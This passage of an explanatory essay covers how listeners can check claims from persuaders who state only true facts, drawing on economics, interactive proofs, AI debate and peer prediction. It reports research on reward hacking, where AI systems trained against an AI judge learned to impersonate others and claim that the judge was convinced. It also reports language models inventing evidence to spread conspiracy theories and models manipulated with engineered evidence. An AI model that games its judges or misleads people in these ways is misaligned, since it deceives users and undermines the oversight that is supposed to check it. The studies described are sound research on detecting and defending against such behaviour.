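A listener can also learn from what the persuader leaves out. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzes a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. If the buyer is skeptical enough, the salesman reveals everything that matters to her. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Suppose used machines have one to five years of life left, all equally likely, and each year is worth £1,000. Every seller has an inspection certificate, which he can show or hide. The buyer pays whatever she expects the machine to be worth.

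1. If all the sellers hid their certificates, she would pay £3,000. Sellers whose machines have four or five years left can get more by showing theirs, so they do.
2. Silence now means one, two or three years, so she pays £2,000 for a machine without a certificate. The sellers with three years left show theirs.
3. Silence now means one or two years, and the price falls to £1,500. The sellers with two years left show theirs.
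4. Silence now means one year. The remaining sellers get £1,000 whether they show the certificate or not.

Economists call this unraveling. In Milgrom's general proof, a salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would. A buyer who understands his strategy is right on average, so any estimates that were too high would have to be offset by others that were too low. Since none are too low, none can be too high.

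A gate that discards claims without a certificate would stop this process, because the listener would keep paying £3,000 for machines without one. Sellers whose machines have one or two years left would stay silent, and she would overpay them by £1,500 on average. When a seller could easily show a certificate but doesn't, the listener should therefore assume the worst.

### When silence is hard to read

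Milgrom's buyer can detect when the salesman is holding something back, but in real life a salesman may truthfully have nothing to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts. In his model, a manager may have no information and can't prove that he has none. Managers with good news disclose it, and those with bad news can pass for managers who know nothing by staying silent.

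Suppose half of 100 sellers never had their machines inspected, and the other half are spread evenly over the five lifetimes. Unraveling now stops partway. The 30 sellers with at least three years left show their certificates. The other 70 are silent, and the buyer pays them about £2,570:

*(50 × £3,000 + 10 × £2,000 + 10 × £1,000) ÷ 70 ≈ £2,570*

The buyer still pays the right price on average, but she overpays the sellers of the worst machines by about £1,570 and underpays the sellers of uninspected ones by about £430. The excuse "we never tested that" therefore works best where honest people often haven't tested it either.

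She can also learn little from silence if she doesn't know what the persuader could have shown. A house buyer may see clean reports on the roof and wiring and not ask about radon, a radioactive gas that can seep in from the ground, because she has never heard of it. Even people who know exactly what is missing may not draw the right conclusion. In the laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected that disclosing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, so they revealed more unfavorable information, but the receivers were no more suspicious.

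A persuader can also use the listener's limited time as an excuse for leaving things out. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then shows her the most favorable ones, and she should assume that each hidden fact is no better than the worst one she has seen. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this. A sender could show a receiver up to one or up to three pieces of evidence, and saw either only that many, 10 or 50. He couldn't alter the evidence, and he wanted the receiver's guess to be as high as possible.

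In theory, a somewhat larger pool of evidence can help the receiver, because it gives the sender more room to convey the truth. But as the pool keeps growing, she eventually learns almost nothing, for the same reason as with the coin. In practice, most senders picked the most flattering evidence. Receivers were more skeptical when the pool was larger, but their guesses were still too high. Their errors were about the same size whether senders hid evidence or selected it, but selection caused more error overall because it was far more common. A minority of senders, whom Farina and colleagues call "deception averse", refused to show flattering evidence when the truth was unflattering. That helped receivers, but a persuader who doesn't care about the truth would show such evidence anyway.

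The receivers in this experiment knew how much evidence the sender had to choose from. A listener outside the laboratory usually has to guess, and she may guess far too low if an AI system can produce thousands of true claims for the persuader to pick from.

### An honest investigation designed to convict

A persuader who reports every result can still mislead by choosing what to investigate. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to question and which tests to run, but must by law report the full outcome.

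With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is exactly 30 in 60, so she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

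Nobody has lied to the judge or hidden anything from her, and she knows why the prosecutor designed the investigation as he did. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30 percent she started with. They do, because she ends up at 50 percent in 60 of 100 cases and at zero in the other 40. The prosecutor designed the investigation so that her remaining doubt doesn't affect the verdict. The perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 50 percent every day used the same method.

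The investigation is worthless to the judge, because she reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100 with it and would also reach 70 by acquitting everyone. She can improve this by announcing in advance that she will convict only on stronger evidence. The prosecutor then has to design a sharper investigation:

| Chance of guilt she requires | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
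|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |

This works only if the judge keeps her word. If she has announced a threshold of 75 percent and the evidence puts the probability of guilt at 70 percent, she must acquit, even though convicting would more likely be right. This is a good argument for a gate, since a rule fixed in advance can hold her to a demanding standard when a case tempts her to relax it. However, a stricter standard helps only if the prosecutor can investigate more precisely. If he can't, or if it costs him too much, the judge will only acquit more guilty people.

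### Persuaders who have to stick to the facts

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well a language model misleads people when its instructions forbid false claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI system instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Nearly all the theories were false. The first three experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another AI system checked its claims.

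| GPT-4o's instructions | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing for it | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence (safeguards removed) | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| May invent evidence (standard model) | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Use only accurate arguments (standard model) | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to mislead people by more than half, while only slightly reducing its ability to correct them. This supports rules that block false claims, but part of the drop came from the 15 percent of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began setting out the facts, and belief fell by about 14 points. A determined persuader wouldn't change sides like this. When the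 model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 percent as large as when it was free to invent evidence.

A few of the claims behind the 4.6-point rise were still false, so true claims may not account for all of it. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by about 5 points under the accuracy rule and by 11.5 points where the standard model was free to invent. They hadn't planned this comparison, and they label the whole third experiment exploratory. Still, false claims alone can't easily explain these results.

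Misleading people with true statements is called paltering. In an old story, a ship's mate who resents his captain writes in the log, "The captain was sober today." The entry is true, so a verifier would accept it, but readers would conclude that the captain was usually drunk. The model could mislead people similarly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, with 41 percent of its claims false; Grok 4 by 21 points, with 82 percent false; and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points, with 89 percent false. The most persuasive of the three therefore had the smallest share of false claims, but the models differ in too many other ways to tell why. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

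Costello and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to repair. After the conversation, they told people that the AI had probably misled them, and had an AI rebut the false claims in a second conversation. In the first two experiments, belief ended up 3 to 6 points below where it had started. Paltering would probably be harder to correct, because a fact-checker has no false claim to rebut and must find the missing context instead. Lie detectors for AI models may not catch it. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, describes a method for catching statements that a model believes to be false, and explicitly excludes statements that are misleading but true.

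AI models have a related weakness. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, built a test called MisBelief from 4,800 false claims based on news articles. One copy of GPT-4.1 drafted evidence for each claim, a second flagged anything that conflicted with known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence until few objections remained. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. The rewritten evidence raised their scores by 93 percent on average. GPT-5's average rating for the hardest claims rose from 1.9 to 3.9, and it changed its advice on 29 percent of 800 practical questions.

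The first drafts hardly affected GPT-5, so most of the persuasive power came from removing anything a reader could refute. But the evidence was invented, so this tested claims that are hard to disprove rather than true ones. Requiring a certificate for each claim would have blocked this evidence, because an invented expert has no record and an invented leak has no document behind it.

Wan and colleagues then had an analyst model read the evidence first and attach a warning about its purpose, such as selective citation. Average belief fell by 8 to 41 percent, depending on the models. With the best analyst, GPT-5's score on the hardest claims fell to 2.8, still well above where it had started. A warning about intent doesn't depend on finding a falsehood, so it could also work against true evidence. But all 4,800 claims were false, so the test doesn't measure how often such warnings would turn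 a reader against honest evidence. Honest advocates also select evidence to support a conclusion, so an analyst that flags selection will flag almost everyone's evidence.

### Attention, order and volume

A persuader can also choose which of the listener's beliefs to target. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) describes experiments in which language models asked people about a strongly held attitude and the belief it rested on. Some people then read a factual argument against that belief, and others read one against a different relevant belief. Both arguments weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect was still there a week later. The argument against the belief underlying the attitude changed the attitude more, and for longer. A persuader who knows what an opinion rests on can therefore change it more with one true fact than with several chosen without that knowledge.

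A persuader can also direct a listener's attention without changing her mind about anything. If he sends her a verified report of every shark attack in the world and nothing about ordinary drownings, she will have no false beliefs about sharks, but she may still spend her safety budget on shark nets instead of lifeguards.

The order of true claims also matters. In 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch described a person to one group as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" and to another with the same words in reverse order. People who heard the good qualities first formed a better impression.

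Even a listener who reasons perfectly can be vulnerable if she acts as soon as she feels sure enough. Suppose she gives a claim a 30 percent chance and will sign a contract when her estimate reaches 80 percent. Ten facts each double the odds, and ten others each halve them. All 20 together would leave her at 30 percent. If the persuader sends the favorable facts first, she reaches 87 percent after four and signs. She can prevent this by setting a decision date in advance and considering everything that has arrived by then, provided the unfavorable facts have reached her.

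Many true claims can mislead a listener when they all rest on the same evidence. Suppose ten newspapers accurately report one survey. If she doubles the odds she gives a conclusion after each report, she will multiply them by 1,024, although the survey justifies doubling them only once. She therefore needs to know where each claim came from as well as whether it is true.

Her verifier can also check only a limited number of claims. If it can handle 50 a day, a persuader who submits 50 true but trivial ones leaves no room for anyone else's. A deposit that he loses when the verifier rejects a claim won't deter him, because the verifier accepts all of his. A fee for every submission would deter him, but it would also shut out honest people with little money.

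### Defenses against selection

The strictest defense is to believe the certified claims and conclude nothing further from them. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which requires a single accurate post to entail the conclusion. This would block the examples of the ship's log and the ten heads, but also most ordinary reasoning, in which many facts each make a conclusion somewhat more likely. People would also find the rule hard to follow, since they draw conclusions without meaning to.

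**Asking for the whole record** is more practical. If the persuader had to number his tosses and register each one before making it, the listener could count the heads herself. She would still need assurance that the record is complete, which is harder to certify than any single entry because it means showing that no other tosses exist. Numbering reveals gaps in a record but not a second record kept elsewhere. She would also need a program to summarize the record, since she can't read 10,000 entries and mustn't let him write the summary.

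Farina and colleagues point out that a law forcing a sender to disclose a fixed number of items does very little when he has many more to choose from, because he already discloses that many and picks the ones that best support his case. To be effective, the law has to require him to disclose every item or specify which ones he must disclose.

**Choosing the questions herself** protects her from a persuader like the prosecutor, because she designs the investigation instead of him. She should write her questions before she hears from the persuader, so that he doesn't influence what she asks. She also has to know the subject well enough to ask about radon. If she doesn't, she can borrow a checklist from people who have made the same decision, such as a surveyor's standard list. The persuader can still reply that he doesn't know, which can be a useful answer for him, as the buyer of used machines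 has seen. She should then pay for the missing test herself or treat the answer as bad news.

Random audits need less effort. If 50 of the persuader's 100 tosses were heads and a listener picks ten at random, the chance that all ten are heads is about one in 1,700. Audits are also good at exposing omissions. If a clinic has left 5 percent of its patients out of its published results, checking 60 randomly chosen patients against those results has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one omission. The listener needs a list of patients that the clinic didn't compile, such as an insurer's, and access to the people on it. Audits work badly when a single item matters more than all the rest. If one record in 10,000 describes a death that the clinic has concealed, checking 60 random records will miss it more than 99 percent of the time.

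An opposing advocate has a reason to look for whatever the persuader left out and show it to the listener. She doesn't have to know what to ask, which makes this the most promising defense for someone who doesn't understand the subject well. But two selective advocates don't necessarily give her a fair picture. Suppose the persuader tosses a coin 100 times and shows her only ten heads. If the opponent may also show ten of the tosses, he will show ten tails, and she will see ten of each whether the coin is fair or biased. The most useful thing he can prove is that the persuader made 100 tosses, so she should let each side submit evidence about how the other chose its evidence.

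Adding speakers can even leave the listener worse off when it is costly to disclose evidence, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Each speaker discloses less when he expects the other to disclose more. The listener could avoid some of this by paying the speakers' costs. Cross-examination can also do harm. In Fluet and Lanzi's model in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, two opposed parties choose what evidence to show a court. Letting one question the other, to persuade the court that he is withholding evidence, makes the verdicts worse unless there are suitable safeguards.

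The listener also has to find an opponent who has comparable skill, can see the same records, and really wants the persuader to fail. Debate between AI systems, which formalizes this idea, has the same requirement. If the persuader can choose or pay the opponent, he can have that opponent raise only the weakest true objections, all of which will pass the verifier.

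## Indirect checks for claims that cannot be tested directly

Some claims have no proof short enough for anyone to read, and others are never publicly shown to be true or false, so forecasts about them can't be resolved. A listener who wants to accept more of these claims needs an indirect check. She can question the persuader, have a rival argue against him, pay people to predict one another's answers, or ask for forecasts of what she would conclude after long reflection. All of these methods let her check more claims, but only a very exact form of questioning is nearly as sound as a proof checker.

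### Questioning a prover who may lie

In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) defines them as exchanges between a fast verifier and a prover with unlimited computing power, after which the verifier accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The prover may lie, but the verifier has an advantage because it picks its questions at random and the prover must answer each one before seeing the next.

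The sum-check protocol is the standard example. Take the expression 3xy + 2x + y. Setting x and y to 0 or 1 in all four possible ways gives 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. Four values are easy to add, but with 100 variables there would be about 10³⁰ of them. The protocol lets a verifier check the total without adding up all the values. All its arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 101.

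1. The prover claims that the total is 9. He adds up the cases for y but leaves x open, which gives 7x + 1, and sends this to the verifier.
2. The verifier checks that 7x + 1 gives values at 0 and 1 that add up to 9. They are 1 and 8. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, where 7x + 1 is 36.
3. The prover now has to show that the remaining sum is 36 when x is 5. He sends 16y + 10. Its values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
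4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 20, where 16y + 10 is 330, or 27 after division by 101. It works out the original expression at x = 5 and y = 20, also gets 27, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims a total of 10 instead. He can't send 7x + 1, because it would fail the first check, so he sends 8x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. Two different straight lines agree at one value at most, and these agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to defend a remaining sum of 41 when the true one is 36. He then has to lie again in the next round, and the verifier will almost certainly find a mismatch when it works out the original expression. Overall, his chance of going undetected is at most 2 in 101.

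*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of the general result. True claims always pass, and the chance that a false one passes is at most:

*number of variables × degree of the expression ÷ size of the number system*

With 100 variables, a degree of 100 and a prime near 2.3 × 10¹⁸, the chance is less than one in 200 trillion, however clever the prover is.

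The method also works for logic, which can be turned into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. Adding up a statement's values over every combination of 0s and 1s counts the ways to make it true, and a total of zero means there are none. Adi Shamir used this idea to prove that two sets of yes-or-no problems are the same, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. IP contains the problems whose answers a prover can establish by answering questions in this way, and PSPACE contains those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

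*A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) explains that Shamir's protocol repeatedly applies sum-check to statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is". One such statement is that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has another move, and so on until White wins. A program that can't play Go could therefore check, with near certainty, a claim about who would win a game with a limited number of turns under perfect play.

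The theorem makes the verifier's job easy, but the prover might need longer than the age of the universe to find the answers. In practice, people use sum-check for smaller jobs, such as checking a long calculation run on someone else's computer. The claim also has to be exact, so misformalization is as much of a risk as it is with machine-checked proofs.

A persuader's best attack is to predict the random numbers. If he knew that the verifier would pick 5, he could claim a total of 10 and send the polynomial 63x + 24. After division by 101, the remainders of its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, and the remainder of its value at 5 is the true 36, so he could answer honestly from then on and pass. A record of the exchange shouldn't convince anyone else, because the two sides could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. Engineers often deal with this by using a scrambling function to compute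 the numbers from the persuader's own messages. He can then try many messages in private until he gets numbers that suit him, so the chance that a false claim passes on any one try has to be tiny.

### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

No calculation can check whether a business partner is honest. Debate can address such a claim because it works in ordinary language, and it narrows a large dispute to one small point. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other while a person judges which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on their claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

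One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob disputes this, so she has to split her count into 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. Bob disputes the 11. She splits that range, and he again picks the half with the false count. A few steps later she is claiming that 91 is prime, and a judge only has to notice that 7 times 13 is 91. For the primes below a billion, this would take about 30 steps.

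Irving and his colleagues prove that, with perfect play on both sides, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate. If a single system gave its answer with supporting evidence and nobody replied, the judge could settle only NP problems, whose "yes" answers come with short evidence that is easy to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of places in the transcript the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Irving and his colleagues call their theorem an analogy, since real debaters don't play perfectly and real judges aren't computer programs.

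The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that power, a liar can make an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her statements is false. Neither he nor Alice knows which one, because they would have to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time for numbers like this.

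This happens outside number theory too. In debates about physics problems, people found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that an equally expert opponent couldn't locate. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because many true claims need them. A dishonest opponent can also claim that a sound argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. Alice then picks a part where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and in the last round the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates. Alice gets a reward only if she was right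 about the direction, and its size depends on how far off Bob was.

Suppose one of Alice's ten parts is false and neither side knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part into ten and hides the flaw again, the error is about one point. She gains very little from lying, even though Bob never finds the flaw.

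Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that for any dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that keeps her average gain small and doesn't need much more computing power than she uses. The bound on Bob's computing power grows about eightfold with each extra part Alice splits a claim into, so she has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof also doesn't give Bob a practical way to find his reply, because its method requires the right answers. The hope is that training will find it. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

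An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in its parts can't change the conclusion much. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. An argument with ten steps that all have to hold is much more fragile. If Alice has only a fragile argument for a true claim, the method tends to reject it. It therefore misses some true claims in order to avoid accepting false ones, which is the right priority when deciding what to accept. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply Lean proofs for the mathematical parts and use this kind of debate for the rest.

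The guarantee covers average rewards during training, not the verdict in a particular debate. It can therefore give a listener some reason to trust a system trained this way, but it doesn't ensure that any particular statement from the system is true.

### Debates in front of human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had strong opinions. The judges were Americans with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge said whether a factual claim about COVID-19 was true, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing for a side chosen at random. After three rounds, the judge answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

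| Judges | Right answers before and after two debaters | Right answers before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Skeptical views | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate beat the single adviser by 10 percentage points overall. Among skeptics, the difference was under 5 points and could have been due to chance. The comparison also somewhat favors debate, because the debate judges were 51 of the 68 people who had already judged the single adviser, and the researchers had picked them for their thoughtful answers.

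When the single adviser, which had no opponent, argued against judges who had started with the right answer, only 49 percent of them kept it. Treated as probabilities, the judges' final confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.335 after the single adviser, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 percent every time. After debate, the score was 0.231.

Rahman and his co-authors used only AI judges for the climate claims. A single adviser made these judges much more accurate when it was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges told to imitate particular people from the human study reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debate. GPT-4o without such instructions reached 69.8 percent, about the same as the human judges.

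*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger human study with stronger debaters. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules). By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When groups of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. When the final question was about a related point instead of the one debated, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

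Debate usually helps people judge claims, and it works much better than listening to one side. But a judge who is wrong 30 or 40 percent of the time is far too unreliable to decide which claims to accept. Even strong confidence doesn't make a judge reliable enough. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84 percent of the time overall, and only 88 percent of the time when they were at least 95 percent confident.

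The debaters in these experiments are also equally capable, but a persuader would try to face a weaker opponent or pick subjects on which the judge's prejudices favor him. The listener can use debate to find the point a dispute depends on, and then ask for a proof, forecast or demonstration of that point. She would then not be relying on the debate for the verdict, although she would still have to judge whether settling that point settles the dispute.

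### Paying people to predict one another

If nobody can check an answer, a listener can still pay people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed this method in 2005 and called it peer prediction.

Suppose half of a city's restaurants are good. A good restaurant pleases 80 percent of its diners, and a bad one pleases 20 percent. If Ann enjoyed her meal, the restaurant is probably good, so the next diner has a 68 percent chance of enjoying his. If she didn't, the chance is 32 percent. An organizer asks Ann only whether she enjoyed the meal, turns her answer into one of these forecasts, and scores it against the next diner's answer. He pays her £1 minus the Brier score. If Ann enjoyed her meal and the next diner is honest, she can expect 78p for saying so and 65p for denying it.

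Each diner therefore does best by being honest if the others are honest. The organizer has to know the percentages, and the diners have to agree that they are correct. But if all the diners say they enjoyed their meals, whatever they ate, each of them gets 90p. This collusion pays them more than honesty does, and a persuader who owns the restaurant would have a reason to arrange it.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organizer to know any percentages. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score has two parts:

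*score for the answer = ln(actual share giving it ÷ typical predicted share)*

*score for the prediction = sum over answers of [actual share × ln(predicted share ÷ actual share)]*

The typical predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 100 dealers say whether a painting is a forgery. Thirty say it is, and each predicts that 30 percent of the dealers will call it a forgery. The other 70 say it is genuine, and each predicts that 10 percent will call it a forgery. The typical prediction is about 14 percent for "forgery" and about 83 percent for "genuine".

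| Answer | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | ln(0.30 ÷ 0.139) = 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Genuine | ln(0.70 ÷ 0.835) = −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.33 |

Honesty improves a person's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A dealer who believes the painting is forged will expect more dealers to agree with him than the others expect, so he expects his honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. Prelec proved that honesty gives the best expected score if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and its members would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

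The Bayesian truth serum rewards sincere answers, which may still be false. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed treating as correct the answer that turns out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many Americans wrongly say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say "no" but expect to be outnumbered. "No" is therefore more common than predicted, even if most people say "yes".

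A persuader can attack this rule with a few false accounts. Suppose 100 honest dealers all say that a painting is genuine and predict that 3 percent of respondents will call it a forgery. He adds ten accounts that call it a forgery and predict that only 1 percent will. "Forgery" is now more than three times as common as predicted, so the rule selects it, although 91 percent of the answers were honest and said "genuine". The false accounts get poor scores for their predictions, but he doesn't mind that.

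The persuader can also change what people believe without altering the payments. If he has convinced all the dealers that a forgery is genuine, they will honestly say so and predict one another's answers perfectly. These methods are weakest against a persuader who can reach everyone. The listener can protect herself by asking people he hasn't reached, choosing them at random, keeping them apart, and including some questions whose answers she already knows. If most of them get those wrong, they may share a false belief about the other questions too.

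Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, apply a similar idea to forecasts made one after another. Each forecaster sees the earlier forecasts and adds a new one, and after each forecast the market may end at random. Nearly everyone is then paid according to how close they were to the final forecast. The final forecast stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts as well as their own evidence. This fails if the forecasters agree on what the final forecast will be instead of trying to work out what is true.

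*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of these methods, is skeptical of settling an ordinary prediction market at its last price. It compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside the market ties the price to the facts. One market settled this way predicted 75 percent of a set of replication results correctly, but its traders had expected the replications to settle it. The organizers switched to the final prices only because the replications took too long. The market's success is therefore weak evidence of how traders would behave if they knew that the facts would never settle their bets.

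### Forecasting what one would conclude

A listener who can't check every claim can check a random sample. Suppose a foundation receives 1,000 grant proposals and has time to study only 20 carefully. For each proposal, a forecaster states the chance that the foundation would want to fund it after two weeks of study. After he has submitted all his forecasts, the foundation picks 20 proposals at random, studies them and scores his forecasts for those. He can't tell in advance which proposals it will pick, so he has a reason to forecast all of them carefully. His average score on the 20 is also a fair estimate of his average on all 1,000.

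Scoring a forecaster on randomly drawn proposals gives little protection against a single lie. Suppose he knows that one proposal has a 10 percent chance of winning approval but says 95 percent, because he would gain £1,000 if the foundation funded it. If the foundation draws that proposal, the lie adds about 0.72 to his expected Brier score, but the chance of drawing it is only one in 50. To make the lie unprofitable, the foundation would have to charge him about £69,000 for each full point of Brier score, which would deter honest forecasters too. If it drew that proposal half the time, about £2,800 would be enough. A listener should therefore give high-stakes questions a greater chance of being drawn, and adjust for this when calculating the average score.

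The harder problem is that the persuader can influence the foundation's reflection. He can forecast that the foundation will like a proposal, wait to see whether it draws that proposal for study, and then send its staff two weeks of brilliant arguments. His record will look excellent, but it will measure his influence over the staff. The foundation can make this harder by sealing the forecasts and keeping secret which proposals it is studying. It can also have two groups study the same proposals separately. If they often reach different conclusions, there may be no stable answer to forecast.

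Somebody still has to decide what the people reflecting may read. If they accept only claims that come with certificates, they will settle few of the questions the listener needed this method for. If they also listen to ordinary arguments, a good persuader can reach them through anyone who repeats his arguments. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls are a compromise. A random sample of citizens reads briefing papers reviewed by people from opposing camps, questions experts from both sides, and then answers a poll. This limits any one side's control over the material, but it doesn't remove arguments that have persuaded the reviewers on both sides.

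The persuader may also have spent years before the reflection began changing what the foundation's staff regard as good evidence. They can then reflect honestly, without interference, and still reach the conclusion he wants. A forecast of considered judgment is therefore only as trustworthy as the judgment it predicts, and the listener has to start protecting that judgment before she needs it.

### Trained models as verifiers

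A trained AI model could decide which claims pass. Reflection is slow and human judges are expensive, while a model can read ordinary prose and judge thousands of claims in a day. However, it learned its standards from examples, and nobody can prove that it will apply them correctly to a new claim.

AI judges' recent error rates are much too high for them to decide which claims to accept. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges that had heard a debate made errors in roughly 8 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the models and the questions. In most of these errors, the judge accepted a wrong answer, which is the kind of error that damages soundness. If a judge accepts 8 percent of false claims and the errors are independent, a persuader who submits ten false claims has a 57 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

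Debate doesn't reliably help model judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be chance. Adding more AI judges brought no significant improvement. On panels of similar judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. Panels of different kinds of judges showed the opposite pattern, which is a good reason to mix them.

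A model's error rate also rises when somebody trains another system to produce outputs it will approve. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes this in systems that learn from an AI judge's verdicts. When only one system spoke, it learned tricks such as impersonating others and announcing that the judge was convinced. Letting an opponent reply and the first speaker answer partly compensated for a weak judge, but the judge still became less reliable as training continued. A persuader with a copy of the listener's model could train against it in the same way before sending her anything.

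She can make this harder by keeping her choice of model private and changing it occasionally. She can also mix her own false claims into those the model judges and count how many it accepts. This measures the model's error rate on falsehoods that she or her helpers could think of, which is probably lower than its error rate on falsehoods from a persuader who argues much better than they do.

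## Which practical beliefs could pass

People rarely act on a single claim. A woman on the US Gulf Coast who hears that a hurricane is two days away has to decide whether to leave. Her decision depends on beliefs about the storm, her house, the road and other people, and only some of these could be checked by proof, forecast or demonstration.

### Eighteen beliefs behind one evacuation

The details below are invented, but most people in her position would rely on something similar.

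| Belief | How she could check it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| If the sea rises 12 feet and her floor is at 9 feet, the water indoors will be 3 feet deep | Proof | Arithmetic |
| If 30,000 cars must leave on a road that carries 2,000 an hour, this will take at least 15 hours | Proof | Arithmetic |
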